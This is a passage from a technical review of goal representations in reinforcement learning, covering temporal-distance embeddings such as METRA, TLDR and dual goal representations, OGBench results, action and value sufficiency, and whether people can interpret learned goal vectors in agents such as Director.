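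The score reflects what the agent did in the past. C would get a low score if the agent usually turned round at B, even though C was only one step away. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the scores describe the mixture of policies that collected the data, and that this mixture may be far from optimal. This matters most offline, where the agent cannot collect better data. According to *ChronoSRL* (2026), researchers have since derived a quasimetric from contrastive embeddings, which brings the two approaches closer together.

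### Skills that travel far

METRA uses temporal distance to discover skills. Skills trained with mutual information may all end close together. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replace mutual information with a measure that also increases with the distance between the states that different skills reach. In its practical form, the agent draws a direction z in a small latent space and tries to maximise

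Σ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))·z, with ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for neighbouring states.

The sum equals (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, the distance the agent has travelled in direction z by the end of the episode. The constraint prevents the encoder φ from inflating this distance, because two states ten steps apart can be at most ten units apart in the latent space.

Temporal distance determines what a small latent space encodes. Suppose a four-legged robot can get from any leg position to any other in ten steps but needs 200 steps to cross the room. Encoding the leg positions allows movements of at most ten units in the latent space, while encoding the robot's location allows up to 200. An encoder with only two latent variables will therefore favour the location. Park, Rybkin and Levine prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a linear version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis with temporal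 distance.

The trained agent can reach a goal g from state s without a separate goal-conditioned policy, by using the skill

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖.

METRA did better on five goal-reaching tasks than two earlier skill-discovery methods and LEXA, which trains a goal-conditioned policy. It was the first method to learn diverse ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid from images alone, although the researchers coloured the floor so that the robot's location was visible in the images. But if the latent space leaves out the leg positions, the agent cannot use a goal image to work out how to stand when it arrives.

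METRA's latent distance is also symmetric, so it can't exceed the number of steps in the shorter direction. With the one-way door, B and C are at most one unit apart even though the way back takes seven steps. Among newer methods, *Time-to-Goal* (2026) learns a symmetric distance that only has to rank states as nearer or farther, while *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) learns a quasimetric, which can differ by direction.

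A METRA skill can also change its meaning. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same vector z produces different paths at different stages of training, because the encoder φ and the policy keep changing. Stored trajectories keep their old labels, so the agent learns from labels that are no longer correct. Even after training, the same z produced different paths when the robot started from a position not used in training. The paper's method, GenDa, relabels each stored trajectory with its direction under the current encoder. It also gives the policy an input that leaves out much of what φ already encodes, such as the robot's location.

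### Choosing goals that are far away

Bae, Park and Lee (2024), in *TLDR*, use a temporal embedding to choose goals, to explore and to reward the agent for reaching them. They train the embedding with QRL's objective but measure distance as the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. From a batch of stored states, the agent picks those with the highest value of

log(1 + average distance to the k nearest neighbours).

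It heads for one of these isolated states, then switches to a second policy that receives a reward for reaching states that are even more isolated. When the agent moves from s to s′ on the way to goal g, its reward is the reduction in temporal distance:

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖.

TLDR and Skew-Fit can prefer different goals. An unusual robot arm position may be rare in the stored data but take only a few steps to reach. Skew-Fit would favour that position as a goal, whereas TLDR would favour states that take a long time to reach.

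Random television pictures should therefore do little to attract a TLDR agent. Each picture can appear one step after the agent switches on the screen, so training keeps all the pictures close together. The drifting ball could be a bigger problem because it takes many steps to cross the scene, and TLDR's objective spreads states apart whether or not the agent caused the change. METRA is less likely to encode the ball because the ball's movements are unrelated to the direction z that the agent is following.

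In two large mazes, a simulated four-legged robot explored much more of the space with TLDR than with METRA or the other methods tested, and only TLDR reached a wide variety of goals. With a simple two-legged runner, METRA explored more than TLDR. TLDR did less well with images. In an image-based kitchen simulation, its agent interacted with all six objects during training but rarely succeeded when given a goal.

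### A goal as a list of distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its temporal distances from all states. For a finite set of states s₁ to s_K, the goal g becomes

φ∨(g) = (d*(s₁, g), d*(s₂, g), …, d*(s_K, g)),

where d* is the temporal distance. With infinitely many states, the list becomes a function that gives the distance to g from any state.

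In the corridor without the one-way door, goal C is represented by the list (2, 1, 0, 1), its distances from A, B, C and D. If a screen on the wall shows one of 1,000 random pictures, the agent can see 4,000 different images, but there are still only four lists, and every image of C has the same one. Adding the one-way door and the passage leaves the list for C unchanged but changes the list for B from (1, 0, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 7, 6), because the agent now has to go all the way round to reach B from C or D. The list can represent this asymmetry because it contains only distances towards the goal.

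Park, Mann and Levine define the distance through the optimal value function, as d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g), where the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. When actions have predictable results, this distance is the number of steps on the shortest path. When results are random, it can differ from the expected number of steps. For example, if the best action leads to the goal in one step half the time and in 21 steps otherwise, the average is 11 steps, but the distance with γ = 0.9 is about 6.5, because discounting gives more weight to the quick outcome.

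### Why the list is enough, and when it ignores noise

The first theorem is that the list is a *sufficient representation*, meaning that it keeps all the information about the goal that an optimal policy needs. The proof constructs such a policy. For each action, the policy looks up the distance d to the goal from every state the action might lead to, converts it to the value γ^d, and averages these values, weighted by how likely each state is. It then takes the action with the highest average, which is optimal because the average is the expected optimal value after the action. In B with goal C and γ = 0.9, moving right leads to a distance of 0 and a value of 1, while moving left leads to a distance of 2 and a value of 0.81, so the agent moves right.

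This policy requires information about where each action leads. The theorem guarantees that the list contains enough information about the goal, but it may still be hard to train a neural network to choose the right actions from it.

The second theorem, which is about noise, assumes that each image reveals exactly one hidden state, such as the robot's cell, and that the agent succeeds when its hidden state matches the goal's. If two images of C have different pictures on the screen, any trajectory that succeeds for one also succeeds for the other at the same moment, so every policy has the same value for both goals. The best achievable value from each state is therefore also the same, and the two lists are identical.

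The proof relies on a definition of success that already excludes the screen. The practical algorithm has no access to the hidden states, and its reward depends on whether the agent has reached the goal observation itself. In the two-ball scene, the time needed to match a whole image also depends on how far the drifting ball is from its place in that image, so the learned distances could still depend on that ball's position.

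### From the list to an embedding

A complete list would be far too long for most environments, and the true distances are unknown. Park, Mann and Levine therefore train two encoders so that

ψ(s)·φ(g)

approximates the value of being in state s with goal g. The reward is −1 on every step before the goal, so a state d steps away has the value −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, two steps give −1.99 and three give −2.97. The learned value is therefore a slightly compressed, negative version of the distance. The vector φ(g), with 256 numbers in most experiments, replaces the list. Together with ψ it gives an estimate of the distance from any state, and with enough dimensions the dot product can approximate any continuous function of s and g.

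They learn these values with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that gives more weight to outcomes that were better than predicted. The method can therefore estimate the results of the best actions in the dataset without evaluating actions that are not there. They then train a separate policy that receives φ(g) in place of the goal observation.

The first test used exact distances on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches the colour of that button and its neighbours. An agent that received each board as a list of its distances from 64 random boards learned much faster and solved more puzzles than one that received the colours directly, even though the colours already contained all the information. Boards that look nearly identical can be many presses apart, and the distances make this explicit.

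### OGBench

Park, Mann and Levine tested the practical version on OGBench, the usual benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides eight types of simulated environment and 85 datasets. The tasks include steering various robots through mazes, moving cubes, opening drawers and solving Lights Out with a robot arm. The longest task, in which a humanoid crosses a giant maze, takes about 3,000 steps. The goal is a complete state, and the score is the average success rate over five pairs of starting states and goals. People decided what counts as success in each task. In a maze, for example, only the robot's location matters.

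Some datasets test a particular ability. In the *stitch* datasets for mazes, every trajectory covers at most four cells, so the agent has to combine up to eight trajectories to reach a distant goal. In the *teleport* mazes, black holes send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end.

Results on these datasets show the weaknesses of both approaches. In a large maze where the robot is a simple point, contrastive learning reached 39% of the goals with ordinary data but none with the stitch data, in which distant states never follow each other. QRL reached 86% with ordinary data and 84% with stitch data. But in a teleport maze of the same size, where a lucky jump makes a distant goal seem close, QRL reached only 4%, while a more conventional method of learning values reached 45% in both mazes. With images of a four-legged robot in a large maze, contrastive learning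 reached 84% and QRL none. When the task was to move two cubes, contrastive learning reached only 10% and QRL 1%.

### Results on 20 tasks

Park, Mann and Levine compared dual representations with the original goal observations and four other learned representations. They used 13 tasks in which the agent receives the state as a list of numbers and 7 in which it receives images. On the 13 tasks without images, they trained policies with three algorithms.

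| Tasks and policy training | Original goal | Best other learned representation | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 with numbers, implicit value learning | 34% | 35% | 41% |
| 13 with numbers, contrastive learning | 33% | 30% | 39% |
| 13 with numbers, imitation | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 with images, without Lights Out | 36% | 22% | 42% |
| 2 with images, Lights Out | 44% | 0% | 0% |

Dual representations had the best or joint best average in every row except the last. With implicit value learning, they raised the success rate from 35% to 60% on a task that involved moving two cubes, but lowered it from 47% to 31% on one where a four-legged robot had to dribble a ball. Over all seven image tasks, the original goals averaged 38%, compared with 30% for dual representations.

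The failure on Lights Out probably comes from processing the current image and the goal separately, much more than from temporal distance. An ordinary policy can stack the current image and the goal image and compare them pixel by pixel from the first layer of the network, but a policy that receives a goal embedding can't. When the researchers made the policy with the original goals process the two images separately, its success rate also fell to zero. They suggest making the goal embedding depend on the current state as well.

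Other tests supported two design choices. The dot product averaged 42%, compared with 38% for a symmetric distance. Training a separate policy worked better on five of six tasks than choosing actions directly from the learned distances. The robot's location may be enough to estimate its distance from the goal, but moving the legs also requires the joint angles.

They also added random noise to the goals in three environments during testing, and dual representations were more robust to it than the original goals. This is some evidence for the second theorem, but training with a drifting ball or a moving crowd would be a harder test.

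### Adding other predictions

Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026), in *MSPR*, argue that temporal distance alone does not organise an embedding well enough. Their multi-scale predictive representations also have to predict what happens from one step to the next. The encoder learns from four predictions:

- the next state, given the current state and action;
- the discounted return of the rest of the recorded trajectory, given the state, action and goal;
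- the next state on the way to a goal, given only the current state and the goal;
- the action that the recorded agent took on the way to that goal.

The return depends on how soon the recorded agent reached the goal, so the second prediction gives information about temporal distance. Errors in the policy and its value estimates do not affect the encoder, whereas a dual representation is learned directly from value estimates and can inherit their errors.

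On 12 OGBench tasks without images, MSPR succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 47% for dual representations and 54% for HIQL, a method with a higher-level policy that sets subgoals. The same learning algorithm without the four predictions reached 46%, so most of the improvement came from the representation. The second prediction mattered most in large mazes. Without it, success fell from 68% to zero for a four-legged robot in a giant maze, and from 58% to zero for a humanoid in a large one.

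On five image tasks, MSPR reached 68%, compared with 49% for dual representations and 75% for HIQL. But MSPR received three successive images at a time, while the others received one. With single images, it reached 55%. Dual representations were far better than MSPR at moving two cubes (57% compared with 13%) and at rearranging several objects (91% compared with 45%).

Such an agent can still confuse places that look alike. In the image mazes, MSPR's agent sometimes stopped at a place that looked almost identical to the goal but was in another part of the maze, and its value estimate there was high. Training with temporal information does not help if the encoder fails to distinguish the two places.

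### A humanoid that steps back to its place

Humanoid robots need goals that combine posture with location. A robot that has been pushed aside may have to leave its target posture briefly to step back to its target location. *BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a method related to contrastive learning. The method judges an action by where it eventually leads, as temporal-distance methods do, but it does not estimate temporal distance.

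BeJEPA encodes the robot's posture, location and heading in one vector, and the reward is the similarity between the current vector and the goal's vector. One network predicts the next vector after an action. Another predicts the discounted average of the vectors that will follow if the robot keeps pursuing the goal. The similarity between this average and the goal's vector gives the long-term value of the action.

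Suppose a robot holds the right posture in the wrong place, with a similarity of 0.6. Stepping back would lower the similarity to 0.4 for one time step and then raise it to 0.9 permanently. With γ = 0.9, staying put has a value of 0.6 and stepping back has a value of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85, so the robot steps back.

In simulation, Yan and colleagues had a humanoid follow recorded human movements for 20 seconds at a time. On one collection of movements, its body parts were on average 22 cm from their target positions in the room with BeJEPA, compared with 53 cm with SONIC, a leading motion-imitation system. SONIC matched the posture itself more closely. In tests with fixed goals, BeJEPA came within 16 cm of the target location on average, while planning with only the one-step predictions came no closer than 68 cm.

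A physical Unitree G1 robot, using a laser scanner to estimate its location, returned to its place after being kicked and stood up from the ground. As the researchers changed the goal, it also knelt, moved forward, turned and came back to its starting point. It received every goal as a target pose and did not choose any itself.

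## What a goal representation must keep, and how much its quality matters

A goal embedding is supposed to leave things out. A robot that has to put a cube on a mark does not need the shadows in the goal image, and its policy is easier to learn without them. But the embedding may also lose something the robot does need. Researchers have set different standards for what it must keep:

- *bounded loss of reward*: an agent that can choose its behaviour only by naming goals in the embedding space earns nearly as much reward as one without this restriction;
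- *value sufficiency*: the current state and the embedding together determine the value, which in goal-reaching tasks usually reflects the distance to the goal;
- *action sufficiency*: the current state and the embedding together determine which actions are best.

An embedding can be value-sufficient without being action-sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose an agent stands in cell B of the corridor A, B, C, D, without the one-way door, and its goal is either A or C, each one step away. An embedding that contains only the distance to the goal is value-sufficient, but the agent cannot tell from it whether to go left or right. If the embedding contains only the direction, it is action-sufficient, but the agent cannot tell whether the goal is C, one step away, or D, two steps away.

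### Choosing subgoals without losing much reward

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents with two policies. Every c steps, the higher-level policy picks a vector g as the subgoal, and the lower-level policy then tries to bring the embedding of the state, f(s), close to g. If f leaves out something important, there may be useful behaviours that no choice of g can produce. Nachum and colleagues measure the damage by the *sub-optimality*

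SubOpt = max over s of [V*(s) − V_f(s)].

Here V* is the value if the higher level can pick any c-step behaviour directly, and V_f is the best value it can achieve by picking subgoals.

Their theorem requires that for every state and every c-step behaviour, some subgoal leads to nearly the same future states. If the probabilities of those states differ by at most ε, in a weighted average over the c steps, then

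SubOpt ≤ Cε, where C = 2γR_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ))

and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. The subgoals only have to reproduce the effects of a behaviour. In the two-ball scene they can ignore the drifting ball at no cost, since it moves the same way whatever the arm does.

With γ = 0.99 and a new subgoal every ten steps, the constant C is about 2,070 times R_max, but two values can differ by at most 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.1. At ε = 0.01, it still allows a loss of about a tenth of the largest possible difference.

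To make ε small, Nachum and colleagues train f together with a second network that predicts the embeddings of the states that follow from a given state and the next c actions. The same bound holds if these predictions are accurate enough and the lower-level reward includes two correction terms besides the distance to g. But the theorem requires accuracy for every state and behaviour, whereas training only improves the average over stored experience, so the guarantee does not apply to the trained agent. The training objective also favours encoding more than the theorem requires, because encoding anything predictable, including the drifting ball's path, improves the predictions.

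In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot walked through mazes and pushed blocks while learning its embedding and both policies at the same time. Except in simple tasks with a moving point, this was the only learned embedding that performed nearly as well as a hand-designed one, the robot's x and y position. The robot mostly made no progress with a variational autoencoder or an embedding trained only through the task reward. When the robot had to push a small block through a corridor, the learned embedding responded more strongly to the block's position than to the robot's own, although nobody had specified that the block mattered.

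### Equal value, different actions

Many offline methods with subgoals take their goal embedding from a value function. HIQL, for example, trains an encoder to help predict values, freezes it, and then uses it for communication between the two policies. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* argues that this can fail even when the values are perfect. It defines the standards through conditional mutual information:

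- value sufficiency: I(value; goal | state, embedding) = 0;
- action sufficiency: I(action; goal | state, embedding) = 0.

The second quantity measures how much information the full goal adds about the best action once the state and the embedding are known. In cell B, with A and C equally likely as goals, it is 1 bit for the embedding that contains only the distance. More data or a larger policy network cannot remove this bit, because the policy receives the same input for both goals.

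This is consistent with the proof by Park and colleagues that temporal distances are enough for an optimal policy, because their representation lists the distances from every state. Goal A has the list (0, 1, 2, 3) and goal C has (2, 1, 0, 1). The lists agree at B and differ everywhere else, so an agent at B can check which neighbouring cell is closer to the goal. HIQL's encoder receives the current state as well as the goal and only has to preserve the value from that state, so it can merge the two goals at B.

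A list of values from every state has the opposite weakness, in that it can keep too much detail. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* proves that if only the exact goal state counts as success, an encoder that sees only the goal and preserves its value from every state cannot merge any two goals, so it would have to keep the shadows. Park and colleagues avoid this by counting an attempt as successful when the hidden states match, even if the images differ.

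The researchers calculated these quantities exactly in a small grid world, where an agent had to carry one of two cubes to a chosen square on a 4 by 4 grid. They tried about 2,000 representations and gave each one the best policy that its information allowed. Success depended much more on the missing action information than on the missing value information. A representation with only the signs of the directions to the cube and the target lost almost no action information (0.0003) but much of the value information (0.99), and agents using it tended to succeed. A representation with only the exact value lost more action information (0.23), and agents using it often failed.

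The researchers then tested HIQL on OGBench tasks in which a robot arm rearranges cubes. To rule out bad subgoals as the cause of failure, they gave the lower-level policy correct subgoals from an optimal trajectory. The policy still succeeded much less often with the value-trained embedding than with one trained to predict actions. The value function's estimates rose reliably along the way to the goal, so the value function did not cause the failures.

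To fix this, they train the encoder together with the lower-level policy, so that the encoder learns whatever helps predict the good actions in the dataset. They prove that the missing action information is at most the amount by which the prediction loss exceeds its theoretical minimum. Success rates in the complete system were as follows.

| Task | HIQL, value-trained embedding | HIQL, action-trained embedding | Better of two methods without subgoals |
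|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% | 69% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| Cube, drawer, window and buttons | 56% | 78% | 54% |
| Cube, from images | 5% | 53% | 13% |
| Several objects, from images | 23% | 53% | 36% |

With noisier data, the gains on the three cube tasks without images were smaller, between 4 and 10 percentage points. With two cubes and clean data, the agent did better without subgoals than with either embedding.

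A goal representation can also keep too much. Raw subgoals contain all the action information, but HIQL reached only 27% with them on two cubes and 23% on three, because the higher-level policy has to predict many irrelevant details. An encoder trained to predict the value of each possible action, Q(s, a, g), did nearly as well as the action-trained one, with 42% and 32%. These action values can distinguish left from right, unlike a single value for the state.

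### Perfect distances in a maze

If embeddings based on temporal distance help because they describe the environment accurately, a perfectly accurate one should help more. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this in OGBench mazes, where a program can compute the shortest paths. They chose up to 256 landmarks and described each goal by its exact distance from all of them. They replaced the learned dual representation with this list and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The distances are measured in maze cells, so they capture the layout exactly but not the robot's posture or speed.

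In six of nine comparisons, the success rates of the exact and learned representations were statistically indistinguishable. In the other three, the exact representation did better twice, by 6.4 and 19.5 points, and worse once, by 8.2 points. Each version had only two to eight runs, so some comparisons could have missed sizeable effects.

The researchers then added noise to the exact distances in a large maze with a four-legged robot, but only for faraway goals. At the highest noise level, the correlation between the encoded and true order of those goals fell from 1.00 to −0.41, so the representation tended to rank them in reverse. Success fell by 6.4 points with implicit value learning and 5.1 with contrastive learning, but neither drop was distinguishable from zero. In one other maze, contrastive learning did much worse with noisy distances, but the results varied widely and each noise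 level had only two runs.

Finally, Sakib and colleagues gave every maze cell a list of random numbers, which contains no distances, and used that as the goal representation. With implicit value learning, the agent reached 31.9% of its goals, compared with 30.0% for exact distances, 32.2% for the learned representation, and only 15.7% for the original goal observation. How the goal is represented therefore matters, but in this maze the agent seems to gain little from the distances beyond a clear label for each place.

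How the policy combines the goal with the state may limit what it can use from the goal. The two vectors are usually joined end to end and fed to an ordinary network. Sakib and colleagues also tried cross-attention, in which the network uses the current state to decide how much weight to give each entry in the goal vector. Making this change in both the policy and the value function raised success from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact distances, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with the learned representation. This is the study's best evidence that accurate distances can help, but it does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because only the exact vector has a separate entry for each landmark. The network also did not appear to compute shortest paths, since it gave more weight to the landmark nearest the goal than to the one on the best route.

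### Where the agent is now

The largest gains came from changing the description of the agent's own position. When Sakib and colleagues added the random cell codes to the current state, success in the same maze rose to about 71%. Adding exact distances to the state gave 64.7%, and adding heavily corrupted distances worked better than adding either the codes or the exact distances.

These codes require a map, so the researchers also tried *position features*, which need only the robot's x and y coordinates. The features are 256 sines and cosines of these coordinates, added to the state. They raised success from 32% to 84% with the learned goal representation and from 15.7% to 71.0% with the original goal observation, so the learned representation still added about 13 points. The improvement did not come from a larger network, and rescaling the coordinates alone made the agent much worse. Sakib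 and colleagues leave open why the features work so well.

Park and colleagues suggested that the goal embedding should depend on the current state. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dual representation and uses cross-attention to adjust it to the current state at every step. Success rose from 28% to 82% in the same large maze and from 3% to 62% for a humanoid in a large maze, but fell from 60% to 35% with two cubes.

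Lei and colleagues suggest that the method helps when the best action depends on a simple comparison between state and goal, such as the offset between two positions. Moving two cubes also requires deciding which one to move first, and a small offset can't capture that decision. Part of the loss occurs because the module rescales the embedding even when the adjustment is switched off, which erases the embedding's length and the information about distance it carries. Versions without this flaw recovered about 8 of the 25 lost points.

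The module was meant to focus on the parts where state and goal differ, but removing that feature made no difference in the large maze. Adding only small, learned corrections to the original embedding did matter. The gain may therefore depend less on the goal than the method's name suggests. Position features reached 84% in this maze with the same kind of goal embedding and the same learning algorithm, without making the embedding depend on the state. Sakib and colleagues also found that cross-attention added little once the state contained a position code. DAGR may work partly by giving the policy a second, more usable description of where the robot is, though neither paper tests this directly.

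### Telling goals apart

Changing the goal embedding raised success on four cubes from 1% to 28%, but replacing exact distances with random numbers in the large maze changed almost nothing. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Sakib and colleagues used only navigation tasks in which the agent receives its state as a list of numbers, two of which give its position. The gains in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* came from manipulation tasks, some of them image-based, where the encoder has to find the relevant details among many others. That study also used subgoals, which a higher-level policy must be able to predict. Random codes would probably do badly there, because neighbouring places would have unrelated codes.

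The experiments also removed different things from the goal representation. Every code in the maze, even the random one, still gave each cell its own label, so the policy could in principle learn the right action for each goal. HIQL's value-trained encoder could give the same embedding to goals that need different actions, and a policy that sees only the embedding cannot tell them apart. On this reading, the results are compatible, because a policy needs goals that call for different actions to stay distinct but can sometimes work without an accurate geometry. Distorting the distances between goals in a manipulation task while keeping every goal distinct would test this. Sakib and colleagues' only manipulation experiments instead concerned cross-attention, which did not help.

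Even if an agent's embedding is an accurate map of the maze, the policy may not use it. In the corruption experiment, the agent did about as well when the far part of the map was badly wrong. Extracting distances from the embedding with a second network doesn't show that the policy uses the map either. Sakib and colleagues trained such networks and found that they also recovered distances almost perfectly from plain coordinates and from random projections, since anything that identifies a place in a fixed maze also determines how far away it is. To find out whether the policy relies on the embedding's geometry, researchers have to change that geometry and observe what the agent does, or examine the trained policy itself.

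## Whether a person can read a learned goal

An agent that acts on an explicit goal embedding might seem easy to predict, because its current goal is a separate vector that a person could inspect before the agent does anything. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) expect this kind of benefit from an agent whose goals people can view as images. People could work out afterwards why the agent failed, and in some situations they could intervene in time. The argument that a goal embedding makes an agent predictable has three premises:

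1. A person can translate the embedding into a description of the outcome it stands for.
2. The policy pursues that outcome.
3. The person knows the range of goals that the agent may set itself.

Suppose the embedding in the two-ball scene is (0.5, −0.2). A person needs the first premise to know that these numbers describe a position for the movable ball, the second to expect the arm to move the ball there, and the third to predict anything about the agent's later goals. If the first two hold, the embedding is an *interpretable goal*, meaning a person can correctly describe from it what the agent will try to bring about.

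Researchers can examine the first premise without looking at the policy, because the goal-achievement function determines which outcomes fulfil a goal.

### Rotating every goal

In a hand-designed goal space, each entry of the vector has a meaning because an engineer gave it one. Training does not do this for a learned embedding. DISCERN's classifier and reward, for example, depend only on the cosine similarities between embeddings. Let Q be a matrix that rotates vectors, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. If Qe(x) replaces e(x) for every image x, then

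(Qe(s))·(Qe(g)) = e(s)ᵀQᵀQe(g) = e(s)·e(g).

For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Rotating both by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99), and their similarity is still 0.6. The rotated embedding therefore has the same training loss and rewards the same behaviour. If the first entry followed the horizontal position of the movable ball, a rotation would spread that information over several entries without changing the loss. Details of the network, such as a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, may favour some axes over others, but those axes need not match anything a person would name. METRA's objective also stays the same if the encoder and the skill directions rotate together.

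Value functions of the form V(s, g) = ψ(s)·φ(g), which dual goal representations and some contrastive methods use, allow even more changes. For any invertible matrix A,

(A⁻ᵀψ(s))·(Aφ(g)) = ψ(s)ᵀA⁻¹Aφ(g) = ψ(s)·φ(g),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Take the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). It turns the goal embedding (−4, 1) into (−3, 2), while A⁻ᵀ turns the state embedding (1, 2) into (1, 0.5). The value is −2 both before and after. A policy that receives φ(g) can compensate as well. If its first layer multiplies the goal by a weight matrix W, then WA⁻¹ gives the same result with the new embedding. Two agents can therefore behave identically and have identical value estimates, although their goal vectors look nothing alike.

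A rotation preserves the distances and angles between goals, but other invertible matrices may not. The matrix above turns the perpendicular goals (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 2), which are 63° apart. With this kind of value function, two goals being close together in a plot is weak evidence that the agent treats them alike. Fixing the length of the embeddings, as some contrastive methods do, rules out most of these matrices but not the rotations.

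A dictionary compiled for one trained agent may therefore be useless for a second agent that differs only in its random starting weights, and it may go out of date while the first agent is still learning. It is safer to rely on quantities that these transformations leave unchanged. With DISCERN, a person could look up which stored images are most similar to the goal. With an inner-product value function, a person could map the states from which the goal has a high value. In the corridor with cells A to D, the values for goal C would peak at C, whatever the vector φ(C) looked like. Both methods show what the agent treats as near the goal, but the person still has to guess what the nearby images or states have in common.

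### Why a variational autoencoder prefers some axes

Goal spaces from variational autoencoders (VAEs) are partly an exception. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) first proves that the general form of the VAE objective has the same symmetry. The prior has the same width in every direction, so if the encoder rotates its codes and the decoder rotates them back, neither the reconstruction nor the KL term changes. In the paper's example, a code for faces has one entry each for the direction of the face, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first entry might be 0.75 times the direction plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. The decoder can rebuild the faces just as well, but the code is now entangled.

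In practice, the encoder breaks the symmetry by adding independent noise to each latent variable. Suppose that moving a large ball by one unit changes the image by 4, and moving a small ball by one unit changes it by 1. If each variable follows one ball, the encoder can add four times as much noise to the small ball's variable as to the large ball's for the same distortion of the image. If the code is at 45° to these axes, each variable moves both balls and changes the image by √((4² + 1²)/2), or about 2.9, so the encoder has to keep the noise fairly low in both. For the same image quality, the KL term is then higher by ln(8.5/4), or about 0.75 nats, where 8.5 and 4 are the products of the two variables' effects in the rotated and aligned codes. Training can avoid this increase by lining up the variables with the balls.

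Rolínek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, assuming that each variable either carries precise information or is pure noise. They call the effect accidental because the independent noise was presumably added to simplify the calculations. The argument also explains why disentangling depends on the aspects of a scene changing the image by different amounts. If both balls changed the image by 4, turning the code would not increase the training loss. The horizontal and vertical positions of a single ball change the image by nearly equal amounts, so the two variables for a ball could settle at an angle to the edges of the image.

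Other effects can align the axes in such cases, but the advantage may be small. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) reports a test with 96 orientations, whose codes form a ring. The ring had no preferred alignment with the axes when the noise was equal in every direction, but it became a rounded square with sides parallel to the axes when each variable had separate noise. This reduced the loss by only 0.011.

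Even perfectly aligned axes have no labels, so a person has to change one variable at a time and look at the decoded images, as Laversanne-Finot and colleagues did.

### Looking at a decoded goal

A decoder avoids the problem of rotated axes. If training had produced a rotated code, it would also have produced a decoder that undoes the rotation, so the decoded image would be the same. Director, the agent that Hafner and colleagues introduced, uses a decoder to display its subgoals as images. It learns a world model that compresses what the agent has seen so far into a vector of 1,024 numbers, predicts how this vector will change, and includes a decoder that turns the vector back into a camera image.

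A higher-level policy, the *manager*, picks a new goal every eight steps. Choosing 1,024 numbers directly would be difficult, so a second autoencoder compresses the vectors into eight symbols with eight possible values each, which gives about 16.8 million codes. The manager picks a code, and the autoencoder expands it into a goal vector g. The lower-level policy, the *worker*, receives the reward

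g·s / max(‖g‖, ‖s‖)²,

where s is the vector for the current state. This equals the cosine similarity if both vectors have the same length, and is smaller otherwise. The manager's own reward comes from the task, plus a bonus for states that the goal autoencoder reconstructs badly, since these are probably new. In the standard version, the worker has no other reward than matching the goal.

Director performed well on tasks where rewards are rare. In four mazes, a simulated four-legged robot had only a first-person camera and body sensors, and earned a reward only while touching a particular object. Director learned to reach the object in all four mazes, while a similar agent without a manager succeeded only in the smallest. Another test required the agent to step on coloured pads in the right order. Director found the correct order even with six pads, when neither of the other agents did.

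These scores show that the goals are useful to the agent. To find out what the goals mean, Hafner and colleagues decoded them into images, which they interpreted themselves. In the survival game Crafter, the decoded goals showed more wood and stone in the inventory at the bottom of the screen, and later a cave or a small island where the agent could hide at night. For a simulated two-legged walker, they showed a body leaning forwards above a shifting floor pattern. Hafner and colleagues conclude that Director chooses meaningful goals across very different environments.

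A person can't tell from a decoded image which parts of it the agent has to match. A Crafter image, for example, shows both an inventory and a landscape. Suppose the inventory contributes a component of length 3 to the goal vector, and the landscape contributes a perpendicular component of length 1. A state with the right inventory and an unrelated landscape then earns a reward of 9/10, and a state with the right landscape and an unrelated inventory earns 1/10. Someone looking at the image might well think the landscape matters more, because it fills most of the image. Hafner and colleagues thought the manager's goals were mainly about the inventory, but a single decoded image would not confirm this. They suggest adding masks in future work, so that the manager could set targets only for the parts of the state that matter at the moment.

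An image of a goal may not show everything the worker has to match. The walker's goal vectors can contain velocities, and Hafner and colleagues think the manager's goals likely also include a high forward speed, which a still image cannot show. Other images make sense only to someone who knows the environment. In a DeepMind Lab maze, the manager set the goal of seeing a teleport animation. The researchers could infer the purpose of this goal because they knew that the animation plays whenever the agent collects the reward object.

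Mattes, Schlosser and Herbrich (2023) extended the design to more than two levels in *Hieros*. Each level has its own world model, and the decoders can turn the subgoals of every level into game images. On 25 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game, Hieros averaged 120% of the human score, compared with 112% for DreamerV3, a leading agent without subgoals. The medians were much lower, at 56% for Hieros and 49% for DreamerV3.

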